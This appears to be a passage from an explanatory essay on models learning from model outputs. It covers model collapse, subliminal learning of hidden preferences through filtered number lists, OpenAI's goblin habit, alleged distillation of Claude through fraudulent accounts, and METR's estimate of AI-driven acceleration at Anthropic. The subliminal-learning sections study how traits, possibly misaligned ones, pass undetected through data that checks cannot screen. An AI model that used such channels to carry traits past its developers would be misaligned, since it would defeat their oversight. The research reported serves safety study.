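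Each model measures distances from the mean of its own sample. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so on average the variance comes out too small by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After k generations, the expected variance is

σ₀²(1 − 1/n)ᵏ

where σ₀² is the true variance. With n = 100, about 37% of it is left after 100 generations. Heights more than three of the original standard deviations from the mean start out at about 1 in 370. They would now be about 1 in 1.4 million, assuming the mean hadn't moved.

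Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when estimating variance corrects the average variance but doesn't prevent the collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance still shrinks towards zero. The average holds steady only because a few sequences of models with growing variance balance the many with shrinking variance.

The number of generations this takes grows roughly in proportion to n. With a million samples per generation, 99.99% of the variance remains after 100 generations. Rare cases disappear much sooner. A word that occurs once in the original text has a 63% chance of surviving one generation and about a 16% chance of surviving ten, according to the formula of Suresh and colleagues. A word that occurs ten times has an 82% chance of surviving ten generations. If later models learn only from earlier ones, a lost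 word never comes back. The time-zone agent's descendants might first lose unusual cases such as Nepal, which is 5 hours and 45 minutes ahead of UTC.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) use the term "model collapse" for the degeneration of models trained on data that earlier models generated. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its outputs converge on a narrow range that barely resembles the original data.

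One experiment used Meta's OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.) The model then read each block of 64 tokens in its training data and wrote the next 64. This output, the same size as the original dataset, became the training data for the next generation. Over nine generations, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

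Part of this loss probably came from beam search, the method the researchers used to produce text. It looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so it would remove rare wording even from an enormous dataset. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers kept a random tenth of the real data in every generation and trained for longer, and performance fell only slightly.

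### Keeping the original data

The second version points to the main reply, that collapse depends on discarding real data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. Errors grew when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones. The larger dataset doesn't explain the difference, because models trained on equally large datasets without the original stories still got worse, though more slowly.

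For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, the expected errors have exact formulas. If the first model's error is 1, they are:

| Generation | Replacing the data | Adding to the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

When each generation's data replaces the previous data, every generation adds the same amount of new error. When the data accumulates instead, the data from generation i makes up only 1/i of the training set when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total added error stays below about 1.64 times what the first generation adds. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result beyond linear regression.

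Models can still get worse when their error is bounded. In this calculation, later models end up with errors about 64% higher than those of the first model, which saw only real data. Rare details can also disappear. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with generated faces, accumulation preserved broad differences between people, but the later models no longer seemed to generate glasses or accessories.

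*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that mixing in real data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. But it counts a lasting disadvantage relative to the same amount of purely real data as collapse, while Gerstgrasser's group asks whether errors grow without limit. An error that stays at 1.64 is collapse only by the first standard. *Position* (2025) also traces much of the dispute to competing definitions.

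According to *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), even a shrinking share of real data can prevent collapse under standard statistical assumptions. The paper also constructs artificial cases where, without those assumptions, collapse is arbitrarily fast. It is unclear which case is closer to a large language model. The Chinese developers mentioned earlier use a great deal of synthetic data and keep producing better models, so mixing real and synthetic data evidently doesn't cause rapid collapse at that scale. A slow loss of rare knowledge would be harder to notice. Wang and colleagues' distilled students matched their teachers on easier mathematics tests but got worse on hard ones.

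Verification is another remedy, mainly for the build-up of errors. A good verifier keeps wrong answers out of the next training set, but it can only choose among answers that a model has produced, so it can't restore a case that no model generates any more. It can even speed up the loss of rare cases, since filtering favours easy tasks, as noted earlier. Developers can counter this by giving each type of task a fixed share of the data, which requires more attempts at the hard ones.

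### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

A verifier also can't remove a trait that leaves no visible trace in the data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described such a case and called it subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model an instruction such as "You love owls" and asked it to continue lists of numbers like 192, 437, 362, 144, 711. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers. Then they took the same base model, without the instruction, and trained it as a student on the remaining answers. The student often came to name the owl as its favourite animal. Misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions, could spread in the same way.

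The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher instructed to love cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training could change all its weights, and 87% of the time with the smallest version of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports similar transfer in models that handle both images and text, including preferences about faces.

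### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

In a simplified example, a teacher and a student start as identical models with two weights, a and b, both set to 0. Each model's number lists depend on a + b, and its preference for owls depends on b. Training raises the teacher's b to 1, so its a + b rises to 1. The student is trained only on the teacher's number lists, so it has to match that sum. Gradient descent raises both of its weights equally, to 0.5 each, and the student ends up with half of the teacher's preference for owls.

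If the student is instead a different model whose number lists depend on a − b, it matches the same lists by setting a to 0.5 and b to −0.5, and ends up disliking owls. The lists pass on the preference only if both models connect numbers and owls in the same way, which is most likely when they share a base model.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the general form. If Δ is the teacher's change in weights and the matrix J describes how the visible outputs respond to each weight, the student's first step is proportional to

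JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this step and Δ is the squared length of JΔ, which can't be negative. So the student's first step moves it partly towards the teacher, unless the teacher's change has no effect on the visible outputs.

That guarantee covers only the first training step from a shared starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested a whole training run. Their teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits and had three extra outputs with no meaning. The student learned only to match those three outputs on images of random noise, yet it then recognised 55% of digits, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

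On average, the student's updates were almost unrelated to digit recognition, but they slightly improved it often enough for the gains to add up. Removing the part of each update that improved digit recognition lowered accuracy to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. Developers can't easily use this as a defence, because they need to know which trait to remove. Keeping the student close to its starting behaviour early in training doesn't require this knowledge, but it lowered accuracy only to 49%.

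In language models, the shared connection seems to be a direction in the model's internal activity. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that an instruction to love an animal shifts this activity in a consistent direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers produces a similar shift in the student. Cancelling the shift in the teacher while it wrote the numbers removed nearly all of the effect. For four animals, including rabbits and frogs, adding the shift directly didn't change the model's preferences, and the preference didn't transfer through numbers either.

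### How far the effect reaches

Subliminal learning is easy to disrupt in some settings. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about preferences when it had the same background instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% for the original model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the basic method clearly worked in only one of four models and failed to pass on a more complex idea, "AI is superior to humans".

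Feng and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can also pass on the preference, though it needs far more data than LoRA. Nief's group therefore seems to have been wrong to conclude that the effect needs LoRA. Feng's group also found that penalties for moving away from the starting weights, which might seem a natural safeguard, made the transfer stronger.

A shared base model isn't strictly necessary either. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number lists under many settings and compared them with control students, whose teachers had no special preference. The table gives the results for small models, mostly from the Pythia family.

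| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer does therefore occur between different models, but it is usually weak. It may be stronger when the teacher writes ordinary text instead of numbers, though Feng and colleagues note that a careful reader can often find faint signs of the preference in such text.

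On-policy distillation, where the teacher grades the student's own text, may be a bigger concern because developers now use it widely. Tang and colleagues found that it passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Training on a few hundred texts had about 90% of the effect of training on 20,000. Much of the transfer happens because the teacher gives animal words a higher probability even in text about other subjects, and the student learns from those probabilities. When the researchers left animal names out of the comparison, transfer fell sharply, though some remained between copies of the same model.

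Most of these experiments involve small models and harmless preferences, so they provide little evidence about how easily a dangerous goal would spread. They do suggest a trade-off for developers who combine specialists. As described earlier, a teacher's skills spread most broadly to a student with the same base model, but in the number experiments, unwanted preferences did too.

### OpenAI's goblins

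A developer can have trouble tracing even a visible flaw. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to overuse metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, but OpenAI investigated again after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

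The source was a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. The reward used to train this personality tended to favour answers with creature words. The habit then spread to answers without the personality. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward made such answers more common, some of the model's answers became examples for later fine-tuning, and the next round of training strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

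The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too, and the developers added an instruction against it to the prompt of the company's coding tool. The account doesn't separate the effect of reused answers from that of the reward itself, so it is unclear how much the habit spread from model to model through data. Mentions of goblins were fairly easy to count, and a bias with no characteristic word would probably have taken longer to find.

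### What checking does to the time saved

Synthetic data is easy to check when a program can do it, as with the artificial applications described earlier, but no such test exists for an unknown preference. Testing the teacher's behaviour isn't enough either, because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents expressed the preference. Simple word filters also remove good data. When OpenAI searched for creature words, most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

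Keeping human data also has drawbacks. If every generation adds as much data as the first and developers keep all of it, the tenth model has ten times as much to train on. New human data is expensive, and web text increasingly includes the output of other models, which is hard to identify. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that this favors companies that collected their data early.

Repairs and checks reduce the time saved, as an invented example shows. Suppose synthetic data would shorten a development cycle by six weeks, but carries a 40% risk of a flaw that takes ten weeks to repair. The expected delay is four weeks, which leaves a saving of two. If two weeks of checks reduce the risk to 10%, the expected delay from repairs falls to one week and the saving rises to three weeks, half of the original six.

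Shorter cycles also let a flaw spread to more models before anyone understands it. OpenAI took about four months from first noticing the goblins to retiring the personality behind them. In that time, a developer that starts a new model every month would start about four, compared with at most one for a developer that starts one every year. The faster developer could wait for each investigation to finish, but then its cycle would be as long as the investigations.

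## Learning from a competitor's model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models secret but sell access to the models. A rival can send questions, save the answers and train on them, although the companies' terms generally forbid this. Follower did this to Leader in the first section's invented example. Since February 2026, American companies have accused several Chinese developers of doing it with millions of questions.

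### What a customer can learn

A customer who asks about the time-zone bug gets a diagnosis and repaired code. The customer usually sees only the words the teacher picked, not the probabilities it gave to each possible word. Collecting many answers to the same question can partly replace those probabilities, but on-policy distillation requires the probabilities themselves.

Records of tool use contain much more. When a model works as an agent, the customer's own computers often run its commands, so the customer sees the complete trajectory, including each command, its result and what the model tried next. Qi (祁, 2026) argues in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American AI models ahead again?") that such records are now the most valuable training data, because they show how a strong model finds a fault and recovers from failed tests.

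A rival's model can also grade answers or invent tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude score answers against marking schemes, which supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning. Anthropic also says that some developers want tens of thousands of practice tasks more than they want answers. A student model that finds its own solutions to such tasks isn't limited to what its teacher can do.

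None of this requires the teacher's weights or probabilities. The SWE-smith student, for example, learned mainly from recorded attempts by Claude, and the student's developers never had Claude's weights.

The missing probabilities probably make this kind of learning less efficient, and it may also improve a narrower range of skills. Li, Kong and colleagues found that a teacher descended from a different base model improved a student mainly on the kind of problem the student practised. If the same is true of training on text, a follower has to collect examples of each skill it wants, which would fit the specific targets Anthropic describes.

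### The allegations and the replies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter dated June 10, which Reuters saw, it accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks through almost 25,000 accounts, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by the American policy group SCSP, combines the two disclosures.

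| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agent reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent reasoning, coding, data analysis, operating computers, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, censored versions of political answers |

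SCSP counts at least 44.8 million exchanges and roughly 49,000 accounts in total. The rows add up to about 45.4 million exchanges, apparently because the total uses Anthropic's rounded figure of 16 million for the first three companies. Qi writes that Anthropic disclosed even larger activity in September.

All of these counts come from Anthropic, which also decided which accounts belonged to which company. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, so it has reasons to stress the problem. The counts may still be right, but nobody outside Anthropic can easily check them.

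They also don't show how much a student learned. If an agent's attempt at a coding task takes 50 exchanges, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would make 260,000 attempts, about 50 times as many as the SWE-smith student trained on. DeepSeek's 150,000 would make only 3,000 attempts. If each exchange were instead a single answer, DeepSeek would have 150,000 answers, well under half of what Thinking Machines used to prepare one small model for on-policy distillation. So MiniMax and Alibaba could have built a large part of their post-training on exchanges like these, but DeepSeek's total looks too small for that, unless Anthropic missed most of its exchanges.

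OpenAI made its own accusation on September 30, blaming Moonshot for wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from the same day, describes an attempt to obtain its models' protected reasoning, which customers don't normally see. In July, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled the company's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*).

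The US government has taken the companies' side. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese developers of carrying out industrial-scale distillation since late 2024. The six were the four in the table plus StepFun and Z.AI.

The accused companies have said little. None of the three accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations in *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop in July. Most of the public reply has come from the Chinese government. Its foreign ministry called the September accusations unfounded smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).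 Its commerce ministry said that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*).

The commerce ministry is right about the technique, and Anthropic accepts that developers routinely distil their own models. Anthropic objects to the lack of permission and the use of false accounts. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some independent researchers saw no proof of the July claims about Kimi K3, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

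### How far behind the followers are

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model that led the index in that period was American. SCSP gives the gap in points, and the first three rows are approximate readings from a chart.

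| Date | American lead on the ECI |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | About 26 points |
| January 2025, with DeepSeek-R1 | About 3 |
| November 2025 | About 9 |
| Mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 against Kimi K3 | 5 |

The gap in points between two models can grow while the lag in months stays the same. If Leader gains 10 points a year and Follower reaches each score six months later, the gap is 5 points. If Leader speeds up to 20 points a year and Follower still reaches each score six months later, the gap grows to 10 points.

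Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag in days, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. He counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the day the first proprietary model with the same score went on sale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that the leaders may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so these figures may understate the real lag.

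Kimi K3.1 Pro looks much weaker on a different test. Artificial Analysis revised its main index in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research and more unpublished questions. Qi reports that Kimi fell from fourth on the old version to twelfth on the new one, where it scored 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

One would expect that drop if imitation transferred the familiar part of a skill better than the hard part, as it did for Wang and colleagues' student models distilled for mathematics. It could equally mean that Moonshot had tuned its model to well-known benchmarks, or that American companies are better at this work. A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed more generally that secretly distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) quotes the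 memorandum and replies that this used to be true but no longer always is, giving the cybersecurity ability of Z.AI's GLM 5.1 as an example.

### Why a smaller gap doesn't show its cause

The gap on the ECI shrank most before January 2025, from about 26 points to 3. The US agencies date the distillation campaigns from late 2024, so most of the catching up came before most of the alleged copying. Since then the gap has widened and narrowed again. Distillation may still have mattered, either because it began earlier than anyone noticed or because the gap would have grown much more without it.

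The shortest lags also leave little time for copying. scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 appeared 37 days after Claude Fable 5 and seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol. Its benchmark scores suggested that it had caught up, though scaling01 disputes that it had. A developer can hardly collect a new model's answers, train on them and test the result in seven days. The campaign that OpenAI disclosed began in the first week of July, as far as the company could see, which was at most about two weeks before Kimi K3 came out. That campaign could have helped with Kimi K3.1 Pro. But if Kimi K3 learned a great deal from American models, they were mostly older ones.

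Still, a follower can move quickly once it has a system for collecting data. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently thought the new model's answers were worth having, though this doesn't show how much they improved MiniMax's own model.

Chinese developers have also had good reasons to become efficient. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined. Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), which describes a visit by American AI specialists to 14 Chinese developers and robotics companies, estimates that China has an eighth of America's usable computing power but that its models are only six to eight months behind American ones. From these figures, it calculates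 that Chinese developers get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of computing power as the usual scaling trends predict.

The article presents that figure as efficiency, but the calculation can't separate efficiency from imitation. It compares the models' actual capability with what their computing power should have produced, so the difference includes anything else that helped. Better designs would raise the figure, and so would training on ten million answers from Claude. Some of the difference may come from sharing within China. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, aiproem reports hearing a similar explanation, in which other companies add their own post-training to DeepSeek's open base models.

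tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a LessWrong post from December, separate capability that China produces itself from capability that it gets from the United States. Home-grown capability comes from domestic chips, talent and data. US-derived capability comes from smuggled chips, distillation, practice environments bought from American suppliers, espionage and returning staff, and the use of American models as assistants. They single out distillation because it may matter a lot and would be easier to stop than most of the others.

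One question in the post is what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. Suppose two followers are both seven months behind Leader, and Leader stops improving. A follower that relies on its own research would catch up in about seven months and then take the lead. One that relies on Leader's outputs would slow down as it ran out of new things to copy. Both followers have the same lag before the pause, so Leader can't tell from the lag which kind it is facing.

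A company could settle part of this by training two copies of one base model, one with its rival's outputs and one without, and measuring how much longer the second took to reach the same score. The accused companies could run this experiment but have little reason to publish the result. If American companies manage to block distillation, the change in lag will be some evidence, but Qi expects tighter limits on chips at the same time, which could also affect the lag.

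Distillation seems likely to save weeks or a few months on particular skills, though the public record doesn't yet support a more exact estimate. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* accepts that Chinese companies have excellent researchers and strong models of their own, but argues that distillation shortens the last, costly stretch between a good base model and a nearly leading one. The skills allegedly targeted, coding and tool use, fit this argument because developers teach them mostly in post-training.

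### Does faster catching up move the frontier?

Training on a competitor's answers doesn't by itself raise the best score any model has achieved. Gradient Flow argues that relying on distillation limits how capable a follower can become. No Chinese model has led Epoch's index since 2023, which is consistent with that argument. The limit isn't absolute, because student models sometimes slightly outperform their teachers. A follower could also learn from several rivals and then add its own reinforcement learning, but it would then have to make some discoveries itself.

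The indirect effects are harder to judge. Suppose an improvement costs Leader $300 million and brings in an extra $50 million a month until Follower matches it. If that takes 12 months, Leader earns $600 million and doubles its money. If distillation cuts the lag to four months, Leader earns $200 million and loses a third of what it spent. An investor who expects this might not fund the improvement at all. Osmonbekov (2026) asks in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* how well a leading company can defend such an advantage.

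But Leader also has a strong reason to release its next model early if Follower is about to match its current one, because the extra income from the current model will soon disappear whether or not Leader builds another. Shorter lags therefore reduce what Leader earns from each advance, but they also increase the income it loses by delaying the next one. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how much customers will pay to use a model that is a few months ahead.

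Commentators disagree about that. Wu (2026), in *Are the US’ AI models better than China’s?*, thinks that cheap models that are good enough for most uses are reducing the profits from expensive ones. Thompson (2026), in *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?*, expects the leading companies to be fine. Qi observes that some OpenAI and Google models now compete on cost per task as well as ability, which suggests that the leaders are responding to cheap rivals by lowering prices. None of this shows whether the leaders are spending more or less on research than they otherwise would.

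Leaders can also protect an advance by hiding more of a model's reasoning or by keeping their best model off the market, though they lose customers either way. But a model that isn't for sale can still help its owner's staff build the next one (the next section covers how much this speeds up research). Qi thinks leaders are already shifting toward keeping models for internal use. Other developers used to be able to learn from each stronger Claude, but increasingly only Anthropic's staff may be able to use it. Followers would then fall further behind, while the frontier might advance as fast as before or faster, with less of it visible to the public.

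### Permission and borrowing

Sequoia Capital proposes letting Western developers of open models legally distil the leading American models. It argues that Chinese companies now benefit from American teacher models, while Western companies that respect the rules do not. Raschka's figures fit this argument, since they put Amazon's Ergo about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they can't show that distillation is the reason for the gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open model, was only 71 days behind the leading models when it came out in 2024.

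Permission would also help with the incentive problem. Leader could sell the right to train on last year's model while withholding this year's, which would bring in money from followers it can't fully stop from copying. The price would have to be low enough that followers preferred paying to copying in secret. Because Leader would probably want to sell access only to models it had already surpassed, the main result would be to make existing capabilities cheaper to reproduce in more places.

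Knowledge also passes from Chinese developers to American ones. Thinking Machines, an American company, ran its distillation experiments on Alibaba's Qwen models, and SWE-smith, a paper by American researchers, also used a Qwen model as the student. Qi writes that American companies have adopted Chinese ideas about efficiency too. An anonymous blog post, *The AI Race Just Got Awkward* (insufferable.dev, 2026), accuses Western companies of copying DeepSeek's memory-saving designs without credit. The accusation is hard to confirm because the leading American companies publish little about how their models work.

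The designs themselves are public. A language model stores intermediate results for all the text it has read, and on long tasks this cache takes up a large share of a chip's memory. By the blog's figures, DeepSeek's first model needed about 389 gigabytes for a million tokens, while its V4.1-Flash needs 0.89 gigabytes, roughly 1/437 as much. With a smaller cache, the same chips can run more agents at once or let each agent read more.

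A leading AI company can gain more from a weaker rival's published design than from the answers of the rival's model, which mostly contain information the leader's model can already produce. The leader can use the design in its next model, starting from a higher level of capability than the rival did. Chinese companies that publish their methods may therefore advance frontier AI more than those that copy Claude, but they lose some of their own advantage by publishing.

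## Measurements of whether AI development is getting faster

Suppose one stage of building a model takes 40% of the development cycle, and a new method makes that stage ten times faster. The stage shrinks to 4% of the old cycle and the other 60% takes as long as before, so the whole cycle becomes

1 / (0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.56

times faster. If the stage took no time at all, the cycle would still be only 1.67 times faster.

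Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best. It sped up one routine in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%, according to an announcement quoted in METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). The routine must have taken up about a twentieth of the training time. If training takes 40% of the development cycle, the cycle became 0.4% shorter, a saving of about a day and a half per year.

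Saving staff time or compute does not always shorten the development cycle. For example, if a developer's staff would spend twelve weeks writing practice tasks during a twelve-week pretraining run, having a model write them in one week saves eleven weeks of staff time. It saves no calendar time, because nobody can use the tasks until pretraining ends. Alibaba's on-policy distillation used a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning, but this shortens the cycle only if the developer was waiting for those chips. Pooling the experience of many copies instead uses more compute to save calendar time.

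Developers can often trade one kind of saving for another, for example by using freed-up chips to run more experiments. The next model might then be better without arriving any earlier. So adding up the savings reported in separate papers won't show whether AI development is getting faster, and researchers have to measure the whole process.

### Code, surveys and research tasks

Much of the public data comes from Anthropic. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, and the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) cites an October securities filing that put Claude's share above 90% for September and daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times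 the 2024 level.

Engineers are unlikely to have become more than five times as productive from one quarter to the next. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure is still informative. If each line is worth as much as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with him.

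In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and losing them in exchange for staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The article calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

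People may answer survey questions about AI's help by thinking of the tasks where it helps them most. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found little evidence in the results, partly because of the small sample and how the company had framed the questions.

Experiments would give better evidence, but they have become difficult to run. METR found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on tasks with the AI tools of early 2025. It began a larger study in August 2025, and METR (2026) reports that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so the new study likely underestimates the benefit.

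The largest measured gains are on single research tasks. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. In another project, agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between poor and perfect supervision in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

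Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the whole range of research and development work. Using ratings by the company's own models, it estimates that Claude led 26% of this work in August under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Even if Claude's share took no time, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, provided the pace of the other 74% stayed the same. That pace probably did change, since Claude also helps with work that people lead. Anthropic expects that people may soon be unable to review code as fast as Claude writes it. Faster coding would then barely speed up the work as a whole, for the same reason that a second tenfold improvement to the 40% stage would barely shorten the cycle.

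### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

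METR received the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models and the date when each one became available to most employees (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). It had no access to the models themselves and did not ask to try them. The dates are useful because an unreleased model can still help to build the next one.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

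| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that an earlier Anthropic document gave an estimate of about 1.7, and that adding the latest unreleased models raised it to 1.9.

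METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look steeper than it was and favour the lower figure. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a worse measure of ability and favour the higher figure. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers and may be a poor guide to messier work.

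AP (2026) described the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate is of how fast scores rise, which could double because each model takes half as long to build or because models improve more on the old schedule. The figure that includes all developers is probably a better guide to the frontier pace than this estimate for one company, though it doesn't measure that pace directly either.

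METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks causes other than AI were important in late 2025. According to Globaia, the acceleration comes mainly from AI helping researchers. AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, although researchers described "signs of life".

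Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because the passages Anthropic removed include METR's reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and describe them in general terms. The AECI estimate is only part of the argument, and METR's confidence rests largely on unpublished data.

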